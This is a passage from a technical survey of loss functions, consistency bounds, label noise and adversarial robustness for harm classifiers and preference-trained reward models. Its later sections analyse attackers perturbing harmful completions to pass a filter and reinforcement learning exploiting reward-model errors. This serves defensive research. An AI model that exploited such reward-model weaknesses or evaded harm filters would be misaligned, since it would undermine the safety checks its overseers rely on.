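With the larger model, the advantage of the weighted hinge loss over a threshold chosen after training falls from 0.087 to 0.028 on the synthetic task and from 0.054 to 0.006 on credit risk, as the theory predicts. A three-class diabetes task is an apparent exception, with the network's cost at 0.754 with a chosen threshold and 0.652 with the hinge-type loss. Poor training is a likelier explanation than limited capacity, because the unweighted network also had a higher cost than the linear model on the training data (0.752 compared with 0.668). None of these tasks involved harm labels. Choosing a threshold after training probably loses little for a large reward model, but it could lose more for a linear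 classifier on top of a frozen network.

### A negative theorem for comparisons

Mohri and Zhong conclude that the standard losses have no useful $H$-consistency bound for neural networks trained on comparisons if the model class meets three assumptions. First, the class contains the model that scores everything zero. Second, for any pair of completions, some model in the class ranks the first higher and some model ranks the second higher. Third, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a pair that no model in the class separates by more than $\varepsilon$. Mohri and Zhong call this last property equicontinuity, although it is weaker than the usual definition. If all three hold, any function $\Gamma$ that is continuous at zero and gives a valid bound for every distribution must be at least 1 everywhere, so the bound guarantees only that the ranking error is at most 100%.

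The proof uses a single pair of completions that no model in the class separates by more than $\varepsilon$, with annotators always judging the second more harmful. The zero model gives a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as ranking the first more harmful, so its ranking error is 1, while the best model's is 0. The zero model's surrogate loss is $\varphi(0)$, and no model in the class can go below $\varphi(\varepsilon)$. Its excess loss is therefore at most $\varphi(0)-\varphi(\varepsilon)$, which shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$. For the logistic loss with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the zero model has an excess loss of at most 0.005 nats but an excess ranking error of 100%. Both minimizability gaps are zero because there is only one pair.

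*Ranking with Abstention* (2023) had already proved a similar result for linear models and neural networks, including when annotators always agree. Its remedy is to let the model abstain from ranking some pairs.

Because the pair is chosen after the class is fixed, the theorem rules out a single bound for all distributions, but not a good bound for a particular dataset. If completions have a maximum length and there are finitely many prompts, there are finitely many pairs. A class that can rank each pair either way can also separate each by some positive amount. The smallest of these amounts is also positive, so the third assumption fails. Bounds can still be weak if that amount is tiny.

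The assumptions also exclude models whose scores can be scaled up freely. If a model ranks a pair correctly, multiplying its scores by a large enough number makes the gap between the two scores as wide as we like. Mohri and Zhong say that language models satisfy equicontinuity because they are continuous, but elsewhere in the paper they treat the outputs of language models as unbounded. The theorem requires a limit on the weights or outputs, which continuity alone does not provide.

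The abstract goes further than the theorem, claiming that the ranking error can stay arbitrarily high even when the surrogate loss falls to zero. This is false for the logistic loss, because the error rate for both pairs and single labels is at most the average loss divided by $\log 2$. For example, a loss of 0.05 nats means at most 7.2% of comparisons are wrong. In the proof, the zero model's excess loss falls to zero, but its loss stays at 0.693 nats.

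This simple bound helps little when annotators disagree, because then no model can bring the loss near zero. In the shoplifting example, the fitted scores had a loss of 0.579 nats, so the bound allows an error rate as high as 84%. Nearly tied pairs also matter for safety, because two sets of instructions that differ by one digit may differ greatly in harm, and a model with bounded weights may barely be able to separate them.

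### Margins between scores

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to require a margin. Suppose every model in the class separates every pair by at least $\gamma$, and for each pair some models reach exactly $+\gamma$ and $-\gamma$. A wrongly ranked pair then has a score difference of at least $\gamma$ in the wrong direction. If annotators pick one completion with probability $\rho$, the wrong order adds at least $|2\rho-1|\,(\varphi(-\gamma)-\varphi(\gamma))$ to the expected loss and exactly $|2\rho-1|$ to the expected error. Averaging over pairs gives

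$$R(f)-R^*(H)+M(H)\;\le\;\frac{L(f)-L^*(H)+M_\varphi(H)}{\varphi(-\gamma)-\varphi(\gamma)}.$$

For the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\beta m})$, the denominator is exactly $\beta\gamma$. With $\beta=\gamma=1$ and no gaps, an excess loss of 0.02 nats allows an excess ranking error of at most 2 percentage points, compared with 20 under the square-root bound.

Neural networks generally cannot meet this condition. If a continuous model prefers one completion for some prompts and the other for different prompts, and we can vary the prompt continuously between them, the score difference must be zero at some point between them. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that the condition therefore suits only models whose preferences are fixed or change abruptly, as in decision trees.

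They also prove that the problem disappears on a finite set of pairs if annotators never disagree, the model can rank every pair correctly, and its scores can grow without limit. This follows from the simple bound above, because no pair can be in the wrong order once the average loss is below $\log 2$ times the frequency of the rarest pair. The result covers only pairs in the finite set.

For ordinary networks, Mohri and Zhong put the margin in the loss instead, replacing $\varphi(m)$ with $\varphi(m-\gamma)$. RePO and SimPO use margins of this kind. Writing $L_\gamma$ and $M_{\varphi,\gamma}$ for the average shifted loss and its gap, they prove that

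$$R(f)-R^*(H)+M(H)\;\le\;\frac{L_\gamma(f)-L_\gamma^*(H)+M_{\varphi,\gamma}(H)}{\varphi(-\gamma)}+A_\gamma(H).$$

The extra term $A_\gamma$ is the margin approximation gap. To calculate it, we find the lowest shifted loss that any model in the class can achieve on each pair separately, average these losses, and divide by $\varphi(-\gamma)$. We then subtract the average of the lowest ranking errors that models in the class can achieve on each pair separately.

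If we substitute these definitions, most terms cancel and leave

$$R(f)\;\le\;\frac{L_\gamma(f)}{\varphi(-\gamma)}.$$

This is the simple bound with a margin added. It also holds at $\gamma=0$, so it does not support Mohri and Zhong's claim that a margin is necessary. A margin doesn't make the bound useful for the nearly tied pair either. With $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the zero model's excess shifted loss is still tiny, but $A_\gamma$ is at least 0.994, so the total still allows an error of 100%. For the exponential loss, a margin has no effect, because shifting the loss only multiplies it by $e^\gamma$.

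### Ranking losses by their tails

Mohri and Zhong then consider models whose score differences cannot exceed $K$. If such a model ranks every pair correctly with the largest possible difference, the simple bound still allows an error of $\varphi(K-\gamma)/\varphi(-\gamma)$. They rank losses by this ratio and conclude that guarantees are better for losses that grow faster for wrong answers. The table shows the ratio for $K=1$ and $\beta=1$. The squared and cubic hinge losses are the second and third powers of the hinge loss.

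| Loss | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Cubic hinge | 0 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

At any fixed positive margin in the table, the cubic hinge loss has the lowest ratio. However, the paper's formula for the $k$th power of the hinge loss, $\left(1-\frac{K}{1+\gamma}\right)^k$, rises towards 1 as the margin grows, although the paper describes the ratio as falling towards zero. Setting the margin far above what the model can reach therefore makes the guarantee worse. The model in this calculation also makes no ranking errors, so the table compares how much each bound overstates the error and does not show which loss trains better models.

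A moderate margin can still tighten the bound. Suppose $K=5$ and the excess shifted loss is 0.02 nats. The total bound, $(0.02+\varphi(K-\gamma))/\varphi(-\gamma)$, is 3.9% without a margin ($\gamma=0$) and reaches its minimum of 2.9% near $\gamma=1.2$.

To test the ranking of losses, Mohri and Zhong trained models on HH-RLHF with a margin of 1, updating only a small set of added weights. Ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO (logistic loss), 94.5% for IPO (a version of DPO with a squared loss), and 99.7% for the cubic hinge loss. They do not say whether the test pairs were held out from training. Annotators disagree often enough that 99.7% on new pairs would be hard to believe, so the results more likely show how quickly models memorise the training data under each loss.

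### Margins that depend on the pair

A fixed margin requires the same separation between two near-identical answers as between two very different ones. Mohri and Zhong's method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), makes the margin proportional to the distance in meaning between the completions, as measured by a separate language model. Their theorem covers a reweighted loss, which divides each pair's loss by $\varphi$ evaluated at the negative of that pair's margin. The training objective omits these weights.

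Mohri and Zhong first trained Llama-3-8B on 100 pairs of completions with the same meaning but different wording. DPO's loss levelled off at 0.170, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. SA-DPO separated the scores of the equivalent completions by 6.32 and DPO by only 1.70, which contradicts Mohri and Zhong's interpretation that SA-DPO avoids inventing differences. Standard DPO also has no margin to relax, so the two objectives should be almost the same on these pairs. Something else probably caused the difference.

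The tests on ordinary preference data are more convincing. Mohri and Zhong set SA-DPO's average margin equal to SimPO's fixed margin, so the comparison isolates the effect of varying the margin. They split the test pairs at the median distance in meaning and averaged ranking accuracy over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
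| UltraFeedback, similar | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

Most of the gains over SimPO are about one percentage point. In a separate test with 200 prompts, an automatic judge chose SA-DPO's answers over DPO's 58.5% of the time, only slightly more than chance could produce with so few prompts.

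These datasets concern general answer quality, and distance in meaning could be a poor guide to harm. "Mix these two chemicals" and "never mix these two chemicals" share most of their words, and a language model may place them close together. SA-DPO would then set a small margin where safety requires a large one. Mohri and Zhong also suggest basing the margin on the difference between a stronger reward model's scores for the two completions, which would suit harm better.

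### Large neural networks

For single labels, the limits of the model class matter less as networks grow. Ko and colleagues allow the harm probability to be a discontinuous function of the input if networks can approximate it well locally. Their error bound then shrinks with more labels at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of input features. A class that closely approximates the log-odds of harm has a minimizability gap near zero, so its $H$-consistency bound is close to the square-root bound for unrestricted scores.

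Mohri and Zhong state that the gaps vanish once the class contains every function, but for comparisons this is true only if the class contains every function of the pair. In the shoplifting example, the gap is the 0.059 nats of excess loss due to triangle-curl, which, as Wills and colleagues showed, a larger network cannot reduce.

These results also assume that training gets close to the lowest average loss on the training data, and no known theorem guarantees this for a large language model.

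Limited data is another obstacle. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* extends an $H$-consistency bound to a finite sample by adding a term for the richness of the class, measured by how well its losses can match random signs. For networks that can memorise arbitrary labels, this term is usually so large that the bound is too loose to use. Such networks can still classify new completions well, but the evidence for that comes from held-out labels.

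Developers also limit the class when they freeze most of a large network. If they train only the final layer, gradient descent can find the minimum of the loss, but the score is linear in fixed features. The scores at that minimum can then have the wrong signs, as in the $wx$ example. Training the whole network makes this less likely, but gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to find the minimum. To check for the problem, a developer can choose a new cut-off on held-out labels, or train more layers, and see whether the error rate falls sharply.

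## Wrong and biased harm labels

A developer who chooses a cut-off on held-out labels needs those labels to be right. The harm probability depends on who labels the completions, so a label can be wrong only relative to some standard. In this section, $\eta(x)$ is the probability that careful, well-informed annotators would call a completion harmful, and $\tilde\eta(x)$ is the probability that its training label is "harmful". A flexible model trained with a calibrated loss learns the best decisions for $\tilde\eta$. These are also best for $\eta$ only if the two probabilities fall on the same side of one half.

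### How errors change the harm probability

Suppose annotators call a harmful completion benign with probability $u(x)$ and a benign one harmful with probability $v(x)$. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive the resulting probability:

$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-u(x))\,\eta(x) + v(x)\,(1-\eta(x)).$$

They assume that $u(x)+v(x)<1$, since otherwise the label would carry no information about harm or be inversely related to it. The table applies the formula to the running example. The last row gives the error rate of a filter that makes the best decisions for $\tilde\eta$, measured against careful annotators' labels.

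| Kind | No errors | 20% of all labels flipped | 30% of harms missed | 70% of harms missed, kind A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.285 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.380 | 0.210 | 0.300 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Error rate | 12.95% | 12.95% | 14.95% | 17.45% |

Symmetric errors flip both labels at the same rate $\rho$, so $\tilde\eta=(1-2\rho)\eta+\rho$. If $\rho$ is below one half, $\tilde\eta$ rises with $\eta$ and equals one half exactly when $\eta$ does, so every decision and the whole ranking stay the same. But the flips push the probabilities towards one half, so mistakes raise the training loss by less. The true excess error is $1/(1-2\rho)$ times the excess error measured on flipped labels. With 20% flips, an excess logistic loss of 0.02 nats therefore allows 33 percentage points of excess error instead of 20.

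Symmetric flips also make every threshold other than one half wrong. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is 0.1, but after the flips all four observed probabilities exceed 0.1, so the filter would block everything. Menon and colleagues' formula for the corrected threshold, $t+\rho(1-2t)$, gives 0.26, which separates drug advice from everyday help again. The developer has to know the flip rate $\rho$ to use this formula.

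If annotators miss 30% of harms and raise no false alarms, the observed probability is $0.7\eta$. The role-play insult's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.42, so the filter passes it. The order of A to D stays the same, and lowering the cut-off to an observed probability of 0.35 (a logistic score of $-0.62$) restores all four decisions.

Changing the cut-off cannot always correct label errors that depend on the completion. Suppose the weapon instructions are written so calmly and persuasively that annotators miss 70% of the harmful ones. The observed probability of a harmful label is then 0.285, lower than for the frank advice about drug doses. The filter lets the weapon instructions through, and reinforcement learning rewards them more than the drug advice.

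Menon and colleagues prove that label errors leave the decisions unchanged if the two flip rates are equal for each completion and always below one half, even when the rate varies between completions. The order can still change. Suppose weapon instructions have a harm probability of 0.95 and insults 0.60. Flipping 40% of the labels on the weapon instructions and none on the insults lowers the first figure to 0.59, so the weapon instructions rank below the insults. Menon and colleagues also prove that the order stays the same if errors are most common near a harm probability of one half and become rarer towards the clear cases, provided the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate never rises with the harm probability. Persuasive weapon instructions break the requirement that errors become rarer towards the clear cases, because they are clearly harmful and annotators mislabel them most often.

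### How much annotators disagree

Recent measurements suggest that errors depend on the kind of harm. *DisaBench* (2026) had four annotators judge language models' outputs for harms to disabled people. Their agreement on whether a response was harmful averaged 0.31 on Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. The annotators' ratings of prompts fit the missed-harms case better. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, so people who disagree about where harm begins may still agree about which harms are worse.

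*Paved with True Intents* (2026) relabelled prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified and found a kappa of 0.55. Training on the new labels instead of the original ones raised the average F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811, a small gain for prompts chosen to be difficult.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models used as annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of examples from the safety dataset BeaverTails, and it predicts more disagreement among people. If both annotators in a pair made errors independently and at the same rate, that disagreement would imply an error rate of 5–11%. However, disagreement rates don't capture the most damaging kind of error, in which the same persuasive text misleads all the annotators and they agree on the wrong label.

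### Symmetric flips in a limited model class

The guarantee for symmetric flips assumes that the model can give each completion its own best score. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, show that the guarantee can fail badly without that assumption. Their data have two features and three kinds of example, all with the same true label. The score is linear without an intercept. The table shows a version in which every completion is harmful and 20% of labels are flipped.

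| Completion | Share | Features | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score at the logistic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | 25% | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.64 |
| "Puller" | 25% | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| "Penalisers" | 50% | (0.05, $-0.05$) | 0.05 | $-0.05$ |

The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly, but the logistic loss is lowest at about (1.64, 2.60), where the filter passes half of the harmful completions. Without restrictions, the best score for every completion would be 1.39, the log-odds of 0.8. Raising the penalisers to that score with the first feature would require a weight of about 28. The large-margin completions would then also score about 28, and each flipped label among them would incur a loss of about 28 nats. The minimum avoids these few large losses by misclassifying many completions with a small loss on each.

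Long and Servedio prove that, for any flip rate between zero and one half, every convex loss fails on some dataset of this form if the loss is smooth, never increases, has a negative slope at zero and approaches zero for large margins. Stopping training early or limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values does not prevent this failure.

The result depends on the classifier being linear. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) shows that decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers trained with the same kinds of loss make the right decisions on the same data. Even adding an intercept to the linear classifier gives this particular example a trivial solution. Linear scores can also do well on some other data. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), if the features are normally distributed, random label flips change the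 length of the fitted weight vector but not its direction, so noise-robust methods can improve only the scale and calibration of the scores. A developer who trains a linear layer on a frozen network does not know in advance which case applies.

### Symmetric losses

Changing the loss is another way out. A loss is symmetric if $\varphi(m)+\varphi(-m)=K$ for some constant $K$. Flipping a label then turns a loss of $\varphi(m)$ into $K-\varphi(m)$, so a model with average loss $L(f)$ on correct labels has an average loss on flipped labels of

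$$\tilde L(f)=(1-\rho)L(f)+\rho\,(K-L(f))=(1-2\rho)L(f)+\rho K.$$

Whichever model has the lowest loss on correct labels also has the lowest loss on flipped ones, however limited the class.

The sigmoid and ramp losses are symmetric but not convex. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves that the only convex symmetric loss, up to scaling and shifting, is a straight line. The paper calls $1-m$ the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss without the floor at zero. It has no minimum unless scores are bounded, because larger margins always lower it. With scores between $-B$ and $B$, the best score is $B$ if the harm probability exceeds one half and $-B$ if it is below one half. On Long and Servedio's data with 40% of labels flipped, the unhinged loss gave an average error rate of 0%, compared with 42% for the hinge loss.

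The unhinged loss can be inaccurate even though it is robust to label flips. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, construct data that a linear rule classifies perfectly, but on which the unhinged loss gives a 50% error rate even with correct labels. Flips do no further harm on this data only because the classifier is already no better than chance. The loss rewards raising an already correct score as much as correcting a wrong one, so easy examples can outweigh difficult ones.

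van Rooyen and colleagues also found robustness in more familiar methods. For linear scores, flips only rescale the squared loss's minimiser, so its decisions stay the same. A strong penalty on squared weights has a similar effect on the logistic loss, because it keeps scores near zero, where the loss is almost a straight line.

Symmetric losses have a drawback for reward models. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that when scores are limited to the range from $-1$ to 1, the best scores under the ramp, sigmoid and unhinged losses indicate only whether the harm probability is above or below one half. In the running example, these scores would tie A with B and C with D, as the hinge loss does, giving an AUC of 0.75. Applying a symmetric loss to pairs with different labels avoids this problem. It also tolerates unequal rates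 of missed harms and false alarms, because these errors then only rescale the average pair loss and add a constant. If annotators miss 30% of harms in the running example, the scale factor is 0.93.

### Bias in comparisons

For comparisons between completions, Nishimori and colleagues claim that unequal error rates reduce to equal ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of pairs in which the first completion is truly the more harmful. Annotators get these pairs wrong with probability $\varepsilon_1$ and the other pairs with probability $\varepsilon_2$, both below one half. The lemma states that the average loss is the same as under symmetric flips at the rate

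$$\varepsilon=\pi\varepsilon_1+(1-\pi)\varepsilon_2.$$

The proof swaps the two completions in a random half of the pairs and reverses those pairs' labels, which leaves the loss unchanged. After the swaps, the first completion is the more harmful one in half of all pairs, and both error rates equal $\varepsilon$. In their example, $\pi=0.8$, $\varepsilon_1=0$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.5$, so 10% of the labels are wrong.

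But $\varepsilon$ is an average over all pairs, while robustness requires equal error rates in both directions for each pair. Suppose a developer always shows a newer model's completion first, and 60% of careful annotators would judge it the more harmful. Annotators who favour the newer model reverse that judgement 40% of the time, but never reverse a judgement that the other completion is more harmful. Only 36% of the labels then mark the newer model's completion as more harmful, so the majority label is wrong. The lemma's rate would be 24%, and symmetric flips at that rate would have left the figure at 55%. Swapping the order of completions in the dataset cannot remove this bias, because annotators were favouring the newer model and not the first position.

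The lemma is therefore false as stated, and it fails in the case that motivates it, where annotators prefer one model's outputs regardless of quality. It does hold when annotators favour whichever completion appears first on the screen, if the developer randomises the positions before labelling. The label on every pair then flips with the same probability, which is the average of the flip rates for the two orders.

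### Experiments with flipped comparisons

Nishimori and colleagues flipped labels symmetrically in their experiments, so the experiments do not depend on the lemma. In the first experiment, each comparison showed two images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the true reward was the digit itself. They drew 10,000 training labels from the Bradley-Terry model, flipped some of them, and trained a small network for 100 passes over the data. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the network scored the larger digit higher. The last column gives the expected percentage of training labels that favour the larger digit, if all digits are equally common.

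| Labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid | Correct training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 83.1 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 74.9 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 66.6 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 58.3 |

The theory for unrestricted models does not predict the logistic loss's drop in ranking accuracy. When all pairs are equally common, the logistic fit orders items by their total wins. Flipping labels with probability $\varepsilon$ changes each win probability from $P$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon$, which preserves the order of the totals. With unlimited data, minimizing the logistic loss would therefore rank all ten digits correctly even at 40% flips.

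Memorisation is a better explanation. The logistic network's accuracy stays within about two and a half points of the share of correct training labels, so it makes mistakes at nearly the same rate as the labels. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) describes this behaviour in image classifiers. If 30% of the dogs in the training set are labelled "cat", a network that fits every training label also classifies roughly 30% of new dogs as cats. The ramp loss probably resists memorisation because it is flat for margins below $-1$. Once the network confidently contradicts a label, that label no longer affects training, whereas the logistic loss has its largest gradients on those labels.

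The second experiment trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons in one pass. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the model's answer was more helpful than a reference answer.

| Dataset | Loss | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Logistic (DPO) | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Anthropic HH | Ramp | 85.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 79.7% |
| Anthropic HH | Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
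| UltraFeedback | Logistic (DPO) | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Ramp | 61.2% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 59.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Sigmoid | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

DPO lost only about five points when 40% of the labels were flipped. This fits the explanation above, since training for a single pass gives the model less opportunity to memorise, although win rates and ranking accuracy are not directly comparable. The sigmoid loss led by 2.5 and 5.2 points with 40% of labels flipped, but it already led by 1.3 and 3.0 points with none flipped, so robustness accounts for only part of its advantage. A version of DPO that corrects the loss using the true flip rate did no better than ordinary DPO. The judge assessed helpfulness, so the results are only indirect evidence about harm.

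### Noise in current preference data

In later experiments, too, random flips shrank the score gaps before they destroyed the ranking. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels in HH-RLHF and found that the average score gap between preferred and rejected completions halved when 16% of labels were swapped for one reward model and 33% for another, while accuracy did not fall proportionally. The logistic loss should have roughly this effect. For a pair on which 95% of annotators agree, flipping 16% of labels lowers the loss-minimising score difference from 2.94 to about 1.4 without changing its sign. At 50% swaps the labels contained no information, but the scores were still not random. The model had come to favour longer completions, and the correlation between score and length was 0.39, up from 0.16 with the original labels.

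More data may compensate for random flips. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a third of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless values, and performance still followed the same trend as with clean labels, though slightly less closely. The paper's theorem predicts this trend under noise only for larger numbers of comparisons, which the paper suggests is because the errors need extra samples to average out. Safety judgements may be especially resilient. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on partly corrupted labels, and their safety scores on RewardBench stayed between 0.743 and 0.895 unless every label was random, though many of those safety pairs may simply be easy. More data would not correct a systematic bias. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests one such bias by flipping labels to favour shorter answers.

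Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many labels are wrong in two datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used software that flags suspicious labels, and it flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 38.97% of HH-RLHF. These figures are hard to interpret as error rates, because such software cannot easily distinguish a mistake from a reasonable minority opinion, and an error that annotators make consistently looks like a correct label.

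The SelectiveRM training method leaves out a fixed share of the data, choosing examples whose labels conflict with the model's predictions for similar texts. Its guarantee covers only the examples it keeps. With harm labels, that could exclude many important cases. In *DisaBench*, a fifth rater settled the disputed cases and called 57 of them harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%. Those figures imply that the first annotators had disagreed about nearly half of all the harmful cases.

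## Adversarial inputs and outputs selected by optimisation

Even a reward model trained on perfect labels can have a low average error and still fail on the outputs that matter most. An attacker can edit a harmful completion until it passes a filter. Reinforcement learning favours outputs with high rewards, including some that are rewarded highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

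### The adversarial 0-1 loss

Suppose an attacker can replace a completion $x$ with any $x'$ no more than a distance $\epsilon$ away. The adversarial 0-1 loss is 1 if at least one of these replacements gets a wrong decision:

$$\ell_\epsilon(f,x,y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf 1\big[\,y f(x')\le 0\,\big].$$

The adversarial error rate is the share of completions that an attacker can cause to be misclassified by making a change within a set limit. This definition treats a completion as a point in space, such as the vector a network uses to represent the text, and assumes that no change within the limit alters the correct label. The assumption suits images better than text, because invisible changes to an image can mislead a classifier, while changing one word of a text can reverse its meaning.

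Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that no convex surrogate is calibrated for this loss when the model is linear. The model's score is $w\cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1, so an attacker can change the score by at most $\epsilon$. A correct decision withstands every attack only if its margin exceeds $\epsilon$, so any score between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ counts as an error whichever label is right.

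When a completion's two labels are equally likely ($\eta=\tfrac12$), the expected adversarial error is one half for a score more than $\epsilon$ from zero and 1 for a score closer to zero. But the expected surrogate loss is $\tfrac12\varphi(s)+\tfrac12\varphi(-s)$, which is never below $\varphi(0)$ if $\varphi$ is convex. A score of zero therefore minimises the surrogate loss, even though its expected adversarial error is 1.

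With the logistic loss, the problem also affects outputs whose harm probability is not exactly one half. The best score is the log-odds of harm, and it lies outside the vulnerable band only if $|2\eta-1|>\tanh(\epsilon/2)$. If $\epsilon=0.5$, the harm probability must be below 0.38 or above 0.62. The role-play insult from the running example has a harm probability of 0.60 and a best score of 0.41, which an attacker could lower to $-0.09$. Bao and colleagues show that the logistic loss is calibrated if every harm probability meets this condition. The hinge loss needs only that harm probabilities stay some fixed distance from one half, because its best score is then as far from zero as the model allows.

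These results come from a corrected version of the paper. The original version used the wrong definition of calibration and claimed that calibration always leads to the lowest adversarial error. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) refuted that claim with a counterexample. In ordinary classification we can choose the best score for each completion separately, but in the adversarial setting neighbouring completions share some of their possible replacements, so we can't choose their scores independently.

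Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*, extend the negative theorem to many other classes of model. A convex loss is not calibrated if, for some input, one model in the class gives a score of zero, another gives positive scores to every input the attacker can reach, and a third gives negative scores to all of them. One-layer neural networks meet this condition, as does the class of all functions. Developers who train against attacks usually minimise a different loss, which is the highest value of $\varphi(yf(x'))$ over the inputs $x'$ the attacker can reach. Awasthi and colleagues prove that this worst-case loss is not calibrated either if $\varphi$ is convex and never increases. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* adds that this loss has no useful $H$-consistency bound for such classes.

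### Scores that alternate around zero

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this failure for unrestricted models. Suppose there is only one input, and it is equally likely to be labelled "harmful" or "benign". A model gives this input a score of $-1/n$ and everything else within the attacker's reach a score of $1/n$. If the label is "harmful", the margin is $-1/n$ at the input itself. If the label is "benign", the attacker can get the same margin by moving to a neighbour. The worst-case loss is therefore $\varphi(-1/n)$ for both labels, and as $n$ grows it approaches $\varphi(0)$, the lowest average any model can achieve. Yet the adversarial error is 1 for every $n$, while a model that gives every input the same positive score has an adversarial error of one half.

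| Scores within the attacker's reach | Worst-case logistic loss (nats) | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 everywhere | 0.6944 | 50% |
| $-0.1$ and 0.1 | 0.7444 | 100% |
| $-0.01$ and 0.01 | 0.6982 | 100% |
| $-0.001$ and 0.001 | 0.6936 | 100% |
| Lowest possible | 0.6931 | 50% |

The model in the fourth row has a lower loss than the first-row model but twice its adversarial error. Ordinary testing would not reveal the difference, because every model is wrong half the time when the label is a coin toss.

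A network whose scores change smoothly from $-1/n$ to $1/n$ within the attacker's reach has the same worst-case loss and adversarial error, so the example does not depend on the jump at a single point. It also works for text, since it needs only two texts that an attacker can swap.

The example still works if the attacker changes only harmful completions, since an attacker may have no reason to get a benign one blocked. We give the input a score of $1/n$ and its neighbours $-1/n$. The filter then blocks the unchanged benign version and passes the harmful version once the attacker has moved it to a neighbour. The loss is again $\varphi(-1/n)$ for both labels.

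Meunier and colleagues also explain why the scores should not be exactly zero. Some definitions count a score of zero as wrong for both labels. Under that rule, convex losses fail even without an attacker when both labels are equally likely, so a proof that relied on it would not show that attacks cause the failure.

### When the guarantee returns

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, work out exactly which losses avoid the problem. They consider continuous losses that never increase and approach zero for large margins. Minimising the worst-case loss leads to the lowest adversarial error for every distribution if and only if

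$$\inf_s\,\Big(\tfrac12\varphi(s)+\tfrac12\varphi(-s)\Big)<\varphi(0).$$

When both labels are equally likely, a score near zero must therefore have a higher average loss than some score further from zero. No convex loss has this property. The sigmoid and ramp losses, which tolerate symmetric label flips, also lack it, because $\varphi(s)+\varphi(-s)$ is constant and every score has the same average loss. The shifted sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{m-\tau})$ with $\tau>0$ has the property. With $\tau=1$, the average loss is 0.73 at a score of zero and approaches 0.5 for very large scores. The loss $\min(1,\max(0,1-m/\rho))$ with $\rho>0$ also has it, and its excess worst-case loss is an upper bound on the excess adversarial error. Both losses are nonconvex, so training may not find the minimum.

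Bao and colleagues tested four losses on linear classifiers that distinguish a handwritten 0 from each of the other digits, with an attacker able to perturb each input by up to 0.1. Averaged over the nine tasks, the adversarial error was 10.3% for a shifted ramp loss, 11.4% for the hinge loss, 13.0% for a shifted sigmoid loss and 28.6% for the logistic loss. This ordering does not match the theory. The sigmoid loss was calibrated but did worse than the hinge loss, and the ramp loss did best with a shift of 0.5, outside the range of 0.9 to 1.1 that their corrected theory requires. The logistic loss may have done worst because the weights had a fixed length, which prevented the large scores that would lower this loss on clear cases.

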